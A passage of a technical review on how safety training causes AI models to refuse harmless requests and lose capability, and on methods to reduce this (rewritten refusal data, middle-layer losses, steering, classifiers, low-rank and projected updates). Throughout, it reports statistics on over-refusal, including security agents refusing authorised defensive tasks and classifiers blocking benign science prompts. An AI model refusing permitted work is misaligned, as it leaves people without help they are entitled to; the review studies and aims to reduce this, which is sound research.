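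Long explanations have no fixed answer options, so researchers would have to test them detail by detail. For the camera question, they would list the steps that only the model without safety training mentioned. They would ask the safety-trained model about each one, for example whether a camera test should include the alarm connection, and also ask it to extend its answer to fourteen steps. If it supplied the missing steps, it had the knowledge and left it out by default. If it did not, retraining it briefly on other facts could show whether the knowledge was still stored.

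Both models should get the same follow-up questions, because almost any model gives more information when asked for it. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that three language models held more factual knowledge internally than they expressed, by a relative 40 percent on average. The study was not about safety training, and such a gap would suggest safety damage only if it grew after safety fine-tuning.

General post-training can change how much a model says while barely changing its knowledge scores. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured what models do by default separately from what they can do when prompted well. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by 0.4 percent on a knowledge test, while its verbosity score worsened by 4.3 percent.

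### Security agents that do not refuse

Defenders of computer systems often have to ask about attacks, so false refusals affect them more than most users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from students defending networks in an authorised competition. Three chat models from 2024 denied or evaded 12.2 percent of the requests. That figure includes advice too vague to use, which the researchers first defined as a separate category and then counted as refusal.

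An agent works through a task in many steps with software tools, so it can fail at more points. It might refuse, stop before a necessary step, or finish with a report that its evidence does not support. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) recorded 1,500 runs on 30 authorised tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a small program. It compared four official models with versions that other developers had altered to refuse less. An automatic score from 0 to 5 measured whether the agent read the right file and named the file, the faulty part of the code, the problem and the evidence.

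| Model | Tasks solved, official | Tasks solved, altered | Evidence score, official | Evidence score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The official Gemma 31B never refused a task, and the records show no sign that it suppressed any steps, but its reports had weaker evidence. It named the expected part of the code in 41 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for the altered version. In one run, it opened the right file and wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function. When told that the work was authorised and defensive, it solved none of the tasks.

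Counting refusals would not have revealed this difference, but safety training probably did not cause most of it. The official Gemma 31B also failed all 100 runs on ordinary coding tasks, while the altered version succeeded in 39. David and Gervais had decided beforehand that a comparable gap on ordinary tasks would rule out an effect specific to security work. Qwen showed no clear difference in the evidence score, and the altered Llama failed mostly because it could not use the tools correctly.

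The official Gemma also had trouble using the tools. In a smaller test with strict rules for formatting commands, it failed all 50 runs because it wrote malformed commands or repeatedly listed the same files, while the altered version had one such failure. These failures disappeared after the researchers made the software less strict, but the official model still succeeded in none of the 50 runs, compared with 10 for the altered one. Since other developers made the altered versions, they may differ from the official models in more than their willingness to answer.

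## Reducing false refusals at low cost

If a model can still answer the harmless questions it refuses, developers only have to correct its decision to answer or refuse, without teaching it anything new. They can change the safety data or the training objective, or intervene while the model runs without changing its weights.

### Safety data without refusal phrases

Most refusals used as training examples begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part causes false refusals. They had a larger model rewrite the replies in 256 safety examples in several versions, then fine-tuned four base models on each version, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Some versions kept only the phrase, only the explanation, or both. In another, the explanation also named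 the act, beginning "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of calling it "this kind of behavior".

The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model failed to answer. The judge counted evasive replies as failures.

| Model | Phrase only | Phrase and explanation | Explanation only | Explanation naming the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 61 | 29 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 51 | 25 | 17 |
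| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 56 | 32 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 63 | 35 | 28 |

Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon when it was trained with both parts, but gave the steps when it was trained on explanations alone. The benefit was at least as large in Qwen2.5-72B, where false refusals fell from 58 to 21 percent.

Safety declined only slightly. The four models complied with 0 to 3 percent of direct harmful requests after training on both parts, 0 to 6 percent after training on explanations alone, and 2 to 8 percent when the explanations named the act. On requests worded to get around refusals, the models trained on explanations alone did about as well as those trained on both parts. The method also takes little work, since it only requires rewriting a few hundred replies.

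Kim and Kim also ran six capability benchmarks and called the differences negligible. The next table shows the change in percentage points when they removed the phrase and kept the explanation.

| Benchmark | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | −5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | +1.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | −0.1 | −1.1 | −2.7 | +0.4 |
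| ARC (school science) | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.5 | +3.3 | +6.4 | −6.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Average | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −1.3 |

The averages barely change, but several scores on MMLU and GSM8K shift by 4 to 7 points. These shifts go in both directions, so chance differences between training runs are a likely cause. The comparison also lacks a model trained without safety data, so it cannot show whether safety training itself lowered these scores.

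### Why a fixed phrase may teach a shortcut

When safety replies in the training data all open with the same stock phrase, a model can predict that opening by learning which requests call for it. It can use any feature that separates harmful requests from ordinary instructions, often just a word like "kill" or "steal". Explanations begin differently for different requests, so the model has to use more of the request to predict them.

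Several of Kim and Kim's tests support this account. On harmful requests, the entropy of Llama's first token was 0.04 after training with the phrase and 1.11 after training without it, so the phrase made the first token almost completely predictable. They also blanked out single words in harmless XSTest prompts to find which words influenced that token. In the 79 prompts they inspected, the influential words after training with the phrase were risky-sounding in 61 percent of cases and uninformative in 30 percent. After training without it, they were relevant to the question in 99 percent of cases.

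Repeating the same phrase increases false refusals even when the phrase is friendly and isn't a refusal. The best evidence is that when the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation, Llama's false refusals rose from 29 to 56 percent, close to the 61 percent with a real refusal phrase. The other three models had smaller increases of 11 to 20 points. Varying the refusal phrase helped less than removing it. With 15 different wordings, Llama's false refusals fell from 61 to 45 percent, but Gemma's stayed at 56 percent.

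In another experiment, the researchers added the phrase only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72 percent of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88 percent, while its answers to questions about drugs and killing hardly changed. But Llama answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever of the five words the researchers chose.

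Length does not explain the results. With a one-sentence explanation about as short as the refusal phrase, Llama had a false refusal rate of 26 percent on XSTest, half the rate with the phrase alone.

### A penalty on middle-layer representations

Developers who cannot rewrite their safety data can change the training objective instead. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also start from the problem of repetitive replies in safety data. In WildJailbreak, a large safety dataset, only 4.8 percent of two-word sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20.5 percent in general instruction data.

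To see what such data does inside a model, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples. They collected the representation of the last prompt token at every layer and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. They then compared the third of these directions with the same direction in a model trained without safety data:

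s = |v · v₀|,

where both vectors have length 1, so s is 1 if the direction has not moved. As the safety share rose from 0 to 40 percent, s fell from 1.0 to 0.85 and false refusals on XSTest rose from 63 to 84 percent. With safety data alone, s was 0.75 and the model refused 97 percent. The starting figure is surprisingly high for a model trained without safety examples, so the measure may count more than ordinary refusals.

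Their remedy, Variance Concentration Loss, adds a term to the usual fine-tuning loss:

L = L_SFT − γ · (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²).

They compute it from the representations in a training batch, taken from layers about 30 to 50 percent of the way through the network. They subtract the mean and find the singular values σ. Each σ² is proportional to the variance along one direction, d is the number of directions, and γ sets the strength of the term. If the first two directions account for 50 and 30 percent of the variance and k is 2, the fraction is 0.8. Training lowers the loss by raising this fraction, which concentrates the variance in a few directions.

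The paper's abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on excessive concentration, and attributes false refusals to concentration. The formula matches the explanation beside it, but both contradict the abstract, so it is unclear why the method works.

Liu and colleagues compared this remedy with four others on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had undergone general post-training that included safety data. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered on three benchmarks, along with its MMLU score.

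| Method | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51 | 53 | 76 | 42 |
| System prompt | 58 | 71 | 65 | 45 |
| Optimised safety prompt (DRO) | 68 | 63 | 71 | 39 |
| Self-contrastive decoding (Self-CD) | 78 | 77 | 43 | 38 |
| Removal of a refusal vector | 58 | 67 | 45 | 37 |
| Variance Concentration Loss | 86 | 76 | 87 | 42 |

In the 8-billion-parameter version, the new loss raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 56 to 89 percent, while the MMLU score fell from 66 to 65 percent. Scores on four safety tests also rose, by 10 to 11 points in the smaller model. Fine-tuning the smaller model took about four hours on A100 GPUs, but the researchers do not report how much of that time the extra term added.

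These results count against the strictest version of the view that safety training changes only the output. Safety data altered representations well before the final layers, and a loss applied to the middle layers changed how often the model refused. But a direction can move without any loss of information, and Liu and colleagues did not train probes to check for such a loss. They also measured the last token of the prompt, where the decision to refuse forms, so part of what they saw may be that decision. Correcting the disturbance did not raise MMLU scores, as it probably would have if the disturbance had damaged stored knowledge.

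*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's representations recognised normal and malicious prompts accurately, but did badly on harmless prompts of the kind models refuse. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 prompts per class made no difference. The model's internal signal seems to be ambiguous for these prompts, so correcting only the last layer may not be enough.

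### Corrections while the model runs

Developers can shift a model's activations away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction, without changing any weights. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applies such shifts to whole layers and to individual attention heads. Removing the shift restores the original model, but *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) notes that research has focused on constructing these interventions and much less on whether they are reliable in deployment.

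Self-CD reduces false refusals by adjusting the model's output probabilities. It runs the model on the same question with and without an instruction that stresses safety, then uses the difference between the two results to correct the probabilities. Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation per token. SCANS shifts the model's activations towards refusal if they indicate a harmful request, and away from refusal otherwise.

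Kim and Kim applied both Self-CD and SCANS to their Llama models. In the model trained on phrases and explanations, Self-CD lowered false refusals on XSTest from 61 to 50 percent, and SCANS lowered them to 48 percent. Better training data lowered them more, to 29 percent, with no extra computation per answer. Adding Self-CD to the model trained on explanations naming the act lowered false refusals further, to 14 percent, but that model then complied with 8 to 9 percent of harmful requests.

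In Liu and colleagues' table, Self-CD helped a great deal on XSTest and OKTest but nearly halved the share of OR-Bench prompts answered. A developer who tested it on only one benchmark could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Example replies in the prompt can have a similar effect. Kim and Kim gave base models a prompt with a few sample conversations, some of which contained harmful requests. Llama failed to answer 48 percent of XSTest prompts when the sample refusals contained both parts, and 19 percent when they contained only explanations. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must have been able to answer many of the prompts it refused.

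### Using a vision-language model's own understanding

A model's middle layers sometimes separate harmful from harmless inputs better than its last ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, used this in three older vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters. In LLaVA-1.5, their method works as follows:

1. It takes the vector h_f at layer 15, where the model has already combined much of the information in the picture and text.
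2. It replaces the vector h_s at layer 13, which contains components important for refusal, with its projection onto the later vector: [(h_s · h_f) / (h_f · h_f)] h_f.
3. The model continues from the altered layer, and a small classifier reads its output scores just before the first token of the reply.
4. If the classifier puts the probability of harm above 0.5, the software refuses the request.

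The classifier needed only 330 labelled examples, and the model needed no fine-tuning. Because layer 15 comes after layer 13, the software has to compute part of the network twice.

The researchers designed the method to add missing refusals, and on one benchmark it cut LLaVA's rate of harmful replies from 97.9 to 0.6 percent. It had only a small effect on accuracy, which changed by at most 0.3 points on two benchmarks of ordinary picture questions in all three models and fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points on a third, MM-Vet. Ordinary safety fine-tuning of LLaVA gave almost the same balance of safety and usefulness, so the method's main advantage was that it needed less training.

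The middle-layer information reduced false alarms. On MM-Vet, the classifier wrongly flagged 4 to 13 percent of harmless questions, compared with 12.5 to 30 percent for the same kind of classifier without the projection. This is promising for correcting false refusals, but the researchers did not test whether the method could make an overcautious model answer more questions.

A more powerful classifier may not help much. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a linear classifier on the activations of a diffusion language model, a type of model that refines a whole passage instead of writing one token at a time. The classifier refused 15.56 percent of harmless XSTest prompts and let 3.31 percent of attacks through. At the same rate of false refusals, two larger classifiers let 2.84 and 3.01 percent through.

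### Separate classifiers

Developers can also leave some refusals to a separate system that screens requests and replies. They can then adjust its threshold without retraining the main model. But this screening has had drawbacks. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

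Their newer system first applies a linear probe to activations that the main model computes anyway. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Only exchanges that the probe flags, about 5.5 percent of traffic, go to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide.

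In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal and used 3.5 percent as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. The 0.05 percent includes justified refusals, so the false refusal rate must be lower.

However, an average over all traffic is weak evidence about the effect on people who work on sensitive subjects. The classifiers target weapons-related content, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened newer models in August 2026 on collections of harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4 percent of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 percent. The classifier therefore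 caused nearly three-quarters of the refusals, and better safety data for the model or a shift in its activations would not have changed them.

Jordan also found that current models answer almost every prompt in the older test sets XSTest and OKTest. Kim and Kim, and Liu and colleagues, report large gains on those tests, but they used small models that falsely refuse much more often, so developers of leading models probably have less to gain.

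### What these corrections cannot repair

Corrections at inference change whether a model answers, so they help only if it can already answer well. They would probably not recover the MMLU points that Qwen3.5-27B lost after refusal training, because refusals are unlikely to have caused that loss. They also cannot undo the distortion in an image encoder like Safe-CLIP's, or restore the steps that a reasoning model leaves out when it answers too soon.

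Pushing a model to answer can also add more wrong answers than right ones, as Gupta and Chakraborty's intervention did for Qwen3-VL on GQA. Developers should therefore check whether the new answers are right as well as count how many refusals disappear.

Separate classifiers can prevent this kind of damage, but only if developers do less safety fine-tuning as a result. Adding a classifier to a model that fine-tuning has already damaged does not repair the damage, and may block more harmless requests. Classifiers are also of little use for models with published weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

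## Limiting what safety training changes in the weights

Developers can also try to keep safety training from disturbing other abilities by restricting how the weights change during training, or by undoing part of the change afterwards.

### How a safety update disturbs other tasks

A layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. If safety training adds ΔW to the matrix, the layer's output changes by ΔW·x. The ΔW learned in training changes the outputs for harmful requests, but the same matrix also processes algebra problems and trivia questions. Unless ΔW·x is zero for those inputs, their outputs change too, a side effect called interference.

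*SAVeR²* subtracts the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with general tasks, which reduces interference but slows safety training. Suppose a model had only two weights, with a gradient of (3, 4) for its loss on general tasks and (5, −10) for its safety loss. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step against the full safety gradient lowers the safety loss by about 0.125 and raises the general loss by about 0.025.

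Scaled to length 1, the general gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and the corrected safety gradient is

(5, −10) − (−5) · (0.6, 0.8) = (8, −6).

A small step now leaves the general loss unchanged and still lowers the safety loss by 0.100, four-fifths as much as before. If the two gradients had pointed in nearly opposite directions, almost none of the safety gradient would have remained.

### LoRA with a rank of 1

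Another approach is to limit how many directions the update can use. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. An update of rank 1 has the form b·aᵀ and changes the output by b(a·x), so it has no effect on any input perpendicular to a. LoRA sets such a limit by training two thin matrices, B and A, and leaving W alone:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the rank and α a constant that scales the update. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank of 1 means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

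Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used this to avoid the safety tax. They first measured how ordinary safety fine-tuning, which updates every weight, had changed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their measure was the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where the σ are the singular values of the weight change, in order of size. Each one gives the strength of the change along one direction. The stable rank is 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole change and 50 if fifty directions contribute equally. In most layers it was between about 40 and 100. Since earlier work had found that one or a few directions can control refusal, Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that most of the change was unnecessary and interfered with reasoning.

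They then trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the short refusals that had caused the large losses in *Safety Tax*. With rank-1 LoRA in the MLPs, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

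In the 14-billion-parameter model, neither raising the rank nor also training the attention weights clearly helped. Each MLP in this model has gate and up projections, which expand the vector, and a down projection, which compresses it. Training only the up projection worked about as well as training all three matrices, and better on programming. On AIME and GPQA, training only layers 17 to 32 of the 48 worked as well as training every layer, though it was slightly worse on programming. Training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave a clearly worse balance.

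These models could therefore learn to refuse without the reasoning loss. Low-rank training may not be the only way to avoid it, though. Both low-rank and full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the best balance in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have closed much of the gap in reasoning.

The comparison also does not show whether full fine-tuning erased the reasoning ability or hid it, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not try to recover it. Their test setup suggests that some of the loss on programming was only refusal. The standard test software starts each reply with a sentence introducing a Python script. They removed this opening because it in effect forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often refuse. They suspect that the opening explains the surprisingly high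 programming scores that earlier researchers reported for such models.

### When extra rank does damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simplified linear model that has mastered one task, the base task, and then learns another. Full fine-tuning replaces the old solution completely. The loss on the base task rises to at least C, which is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. With LoRA, apart from a small remainder, the loss is at most

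C · (r − r_new) / D,

where r_new is the number of directions the new task needs and D is the stable rank of the base task's solution. The formula applies when r is at least r_new.

The damage comes from LoRA's extra directions, meaning those beyond what it needs to learn the new task. LoRA can use them to cancel the strongest directions of the old solution, which slightly lowers its training loss because those directions only add noise to the new task. If the old solution has a stable rank of 118.5, the damage from three extra directions is at most 2.5 percent of C. That limit rises to 19 percent at a stable rank of 15.5, and at 1.2 the formula gives no guarantee. If LoRA's own rank is too low, however, the model cannot learn the new task.

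By this account, LoRA should work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability being protected is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and scores on three language tests. They suggest that following instructions takes fewer directions than reasoning does, but they did not measure this. The model was much smaller than the others, so its size could also explain the result.

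A low rank does not guarantee that a model keeps its benchmark scores. Barmina and colleagues also used rank-1 LoRA, and Qwen3.5-27B still lost 4 points on MMLU.

LoRA may also make a model less safe than full fine-tuning does. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) say that LoRA consistently does worse on safety tests. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman in support, although those two found comparable safety. Wang's team thinks the directions relevant to safety are mixed up with unrelated concepts, so training that starts from random values may settle on poor directions. They instead start LoRA from directions that a sparse autoencoder links to safe and unsafe replies. With this method, Gemma-2-9B gave safe replies to 99.6 percent of the test prompts, 7.4 points more than with full fine-tuning, although the training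 changed only 0.19 percent of its parameters.

### Removing the overlap from each gradient

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues apply the correction from the two-weight example to whole models. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, works as follows:

1. Developers choose a small reference set for each ability they want to protect. The main experiments used one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with 100 to 200 examples each.
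2. Every few steps (30 in SFT, 5 in DPO), the software computes the gradient of the loss on each reference set.
3. It converts these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, u₁, u₂ and so on, and drops any that nearly duplicate another.
4. At each training step, it computes the safety gradient g and subtracts the parts that lie along those vectors: g̃ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ)uⱼ.
5. It updates the weights with g̃ instead of g.

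Sun and colleagues prove that this direction lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave the reference losses unchanged to first order. Unlike the correction in *SAVeR²*, their method removes the overlap even when the safety step would have improved the general task.

Two chat models went through safety training on 10,000 examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. The table shows the results in percent. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, and a higher score in this table means safer replies. SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions without answer options, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

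| Model and training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 99.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 99.9 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general data mixed in | 75.7 | 4.1 | 66.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient projection | 94.5 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
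| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general data mixed in | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Projection kept most of the safety gain and prevented much of the loss on IFEval, although Llama still ended almost 10 points below its original score. However, Qwen scored lower on MMLU with projection than without it. Mixing in 10,000 general examples protected Llama's IFEval score about as well but lost much of the safety gain.

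LoRA did very badly in this comparison, which supports Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that its benefit does not carry over to ordinary chat models. At least some of the damage was in the output policy. The LoRA version of Llama scored 10.3 percent on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25 percent, so it must often have failed to choose any option.

The protection depends on the choice of reference data. In Qwen models trained with DPO alone, the SimpleQA score was 1.6 percent without projection and 1.9 percent when the reference set covered only helpfulness. When the set covered only truthfulness, the score was 3.2 percent, but the IFEval score fell from 63.2 to 61.7. The reference gradients also go out of date. When the researchers computed them only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.5 percent, about the same as without projection.

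As with *SAVeR²*, the correction holds only to first order, because the loss surface is curved and the gradients change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning weakens safety. It argues that first-order projection protects a model only temporarily, because curvature bends the updates back into sensitive directions. The same argument should apply to protecting general abilities.

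Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this particular weakness by using activations instead of gradients. They run general text through the original model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. They then restrict reinforcement learning to updates for which ΔW·K = 0, so that

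(W + ΔW)K = WK.

The outputs for the recorded text then stay the same however much the weights change. In practice they match only approximately, because real inputs vary at least slightly in every direction and the researchers have to ignore the smallest variations. The equation also applies only to text that resembles the recorded sample.

Niu and colleagues report large gains in safety with almost no loss on seven general benchmarks. However, *SafeSteer* reports that in its tests the method left three of four models about as unsafe as before. A model that hardly changes keeps its abilities, so preserved ability means little unless safety also improves.

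### Training on 50 tokens

*SafeSteer* limits which output probabilities the training targets, and takes three steps:

1. It makes a "teacher" by adding the refusal direction to the model's activations at every token. The teacher refuses everything, even harmless requests.
2. It lets the teacher reply to 160 harmless prompts and finds the 50 tokens whose probability rises most consistently compared with the original model.
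3. It trains a copy of the original model, the "student", on 100 harmful requests. The student writes eight replies to each, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

The loss at each position is

L = Σ p_s(v) · log [p_s(v) / p_t(v)],

where p_s(v) and p_t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, and the sum covers only the 50 chosen tokens. If the researchers looked only at the first token of the teacher's replies, they mostly found words such as "Sorry". With the first seven tokens, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" dominated.

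The table shows the average share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer across seven benchmarks, the average score on five capability benchmarks, and the score on one of those five, AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older, weaker model.

| Model | Harmful answers | Capability | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 → 0.91% | 71.68 → 71.39 | 96.0 → 94.8 |
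| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 → 1.48% | 68.90 → 69.17 | 96.0 → 94.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 → 4.06% | 63.61 → 62.86 | 92.8 → 90.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 → 3.54% | 63.64 → 63.18 | 96.2 → 95.3 |

The averages hardly moved, but AlpacaEval scores fell by 1 to 2 points in every model. AlpacaEval is the only one of the five benchmarks that scores open-ended answers, so the answers may have become slightly less helpful without affecting the other scores. None of the benchmarks measures false refusals, which is a notable gap because the method uses a teacher that refuses everything. The models were also already fairly safe, so there was little room to make them safer, especially Llama-3-8B.

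Limiting the loss to 50 tokens helped, since the average score on mathematics and programming fell by another 0.4 to 3.9 points when the researchers applied the loss to the whole vocabulary. The limit makes interference less likely but does not rule it out, because the updates still change weights that every token shares.

The method also depends on choosing the right tokens. In one test, the researchers chose them from the original Llama-3-8B's replies instead of the teacher's. They were mostly line breaks, and the trained model inserted blank lines instead of refusing. Its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1 to 75 percent.

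### Repairing the weights afterwards

*Spectral Unforgetting* describes a way to repair models that training has already damaged. The method needs only the weights from before and after the damage, without any data or further training. The researchers tested it on models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks such as answering medical questions, not on models that had undergone safety fine-tuning.

The repair treats each matrix of weight changes as a few strong directions necessary for the new task plus many weak ones that are mostly noise from training. It computes the matrix's singular values and sets the small ones to zero. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value, a threshold from random matrix theory. The repair then adds the remaining change to the original weights.

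Across 14 combinations of model and task, the repair reversed 81 percent of the damage on average. It kept 73 percent of the improvements on other benchmarks and 97 percent of the accuracy on the new task. For the Qwen model whose GSM8K score had collapsed after training on medical questions, the repair recovered about 88 percent of the loss, bringing the score to roughly 82 percent.

The repair also reduced false refusals on XSTest. Training a Qwen model on factual questions from Wikipedia had raised the rate from 2.8 to 15.6 percent, and the repair lowered it to 4.0 percent.

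These results are evidence that the new task did not require much of the damage. They are weaker evidence that the damaged model still stored the ability, because the repair restores part of the original weights. Restoring all of them would recover even an ability that training had completely erased.

The repair might also fail after refusal training. If refusal training hides knowledge through a common shift like the one Palit and colleagues found, that shift is probably one of the strong directions, which this repair leaves in place.

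### Does safety have its own subspace?

Several methods for protecting safety assume that it occupies a subspace, a limited set of directions in the weights that other abilities do not use. If so, developers could block later fine-tuning from changing those directions.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their candidate subspaces were the strongest directions in the weight changes from general post-training and from safety-specific training. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful replies. When they kept only the part of an update that lay in a candidate subspace, the mathematics update improved mathematics more than an update restricted to random directions did, but the harmful update also made the model more harmful. Any change in these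 directions seems to have a large effect.

They also trained models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful replies, then removed the part of the weight update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, and mathematics accuracy fell faster. Finally, they compared the main directions of different updates. The pair that overlapped most was mathematics and harmful updates in models with general post-training, and mathematics and safety updates in models with safety-specific training.

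Ponkshe and colleagues extend this conclusion to activations, because harmful and harmless prompts activate largely the same subspaces. That evidence is weaker because two groups of points can spread out along the same directions and still have different averages, and that difference is enough for a probe to tell them apart. The probes in Cao and colleagues' study distinguished the researchers' own harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly.

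Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for safety. They ran each method with ten different datasets of harmful requests, then divided the number of weights or other components selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one. A stable safety region would give a value of 1. Most values were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one method scored 0.01 on a Mistral model. They could not reproduce the results of the fourth method, which looks for whole layers.

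Excluding components that also mattered for harmless requests reduced the overlap. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 0.29 to 0.18 for a method that selects individual weights and from 0.62 to 0.16 for one that selects neurons.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reliably find a safety region that does not depend on the dataset. But the first of those methods selected only 1 percent of the weights in each run, and ten random selections of that size would share almost no weights. The runs therefore do find a common set of weights, although much of that set also supports general abilities.

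Low-rank training can succeed even if no separate safety subspace exists. It needs only one change that makes the model refuse, and many different changes may do that. Other abilities may also depend on the direction that training changes, but if an ability depends about equally on a hundred directions, disturbing one of them may do it little harm.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory assumes that the two tasks use inputs from perpendicular subspaces, which is not true of real prompts. But one of their experiments suggests that separation matters less than the number of directions. LoRA's updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full fine-tuning's did. Reducing the overlap further improved the balance between safety and reasoning only modestly, and not on every benchmark.

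Gradient projection measures the directions that general tasks are using at the time, so it does not need to locate safety either. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama's StrongREJECT score was 94.5 percent with projection and 99.9 percent without it, so safety and general ability were at least partly separable. If they had been completely entangled, removing the general-task directions would have left nothing to train safety with.

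### Compute, data and assumptions

| Method | Data | Compute | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA | Harmful requests with refusals | Half as many GPUs as full fine-tuning, for twice as many passes | Refusal needs few directions and the protected ability uses many |
| Gradient projection | 10,000 safety examples, plus 100 to 200 for each protected ability | 2 h 56 min, compared with 1 h 49 min for ordinary SFT | Steps are small and the reference data represent what matters |
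| Null-space projection | 40 percent of a public safety dataset, plus general text | One decomposition per matrix, then a projection at each step | The recorded text covers the abilities to protect |
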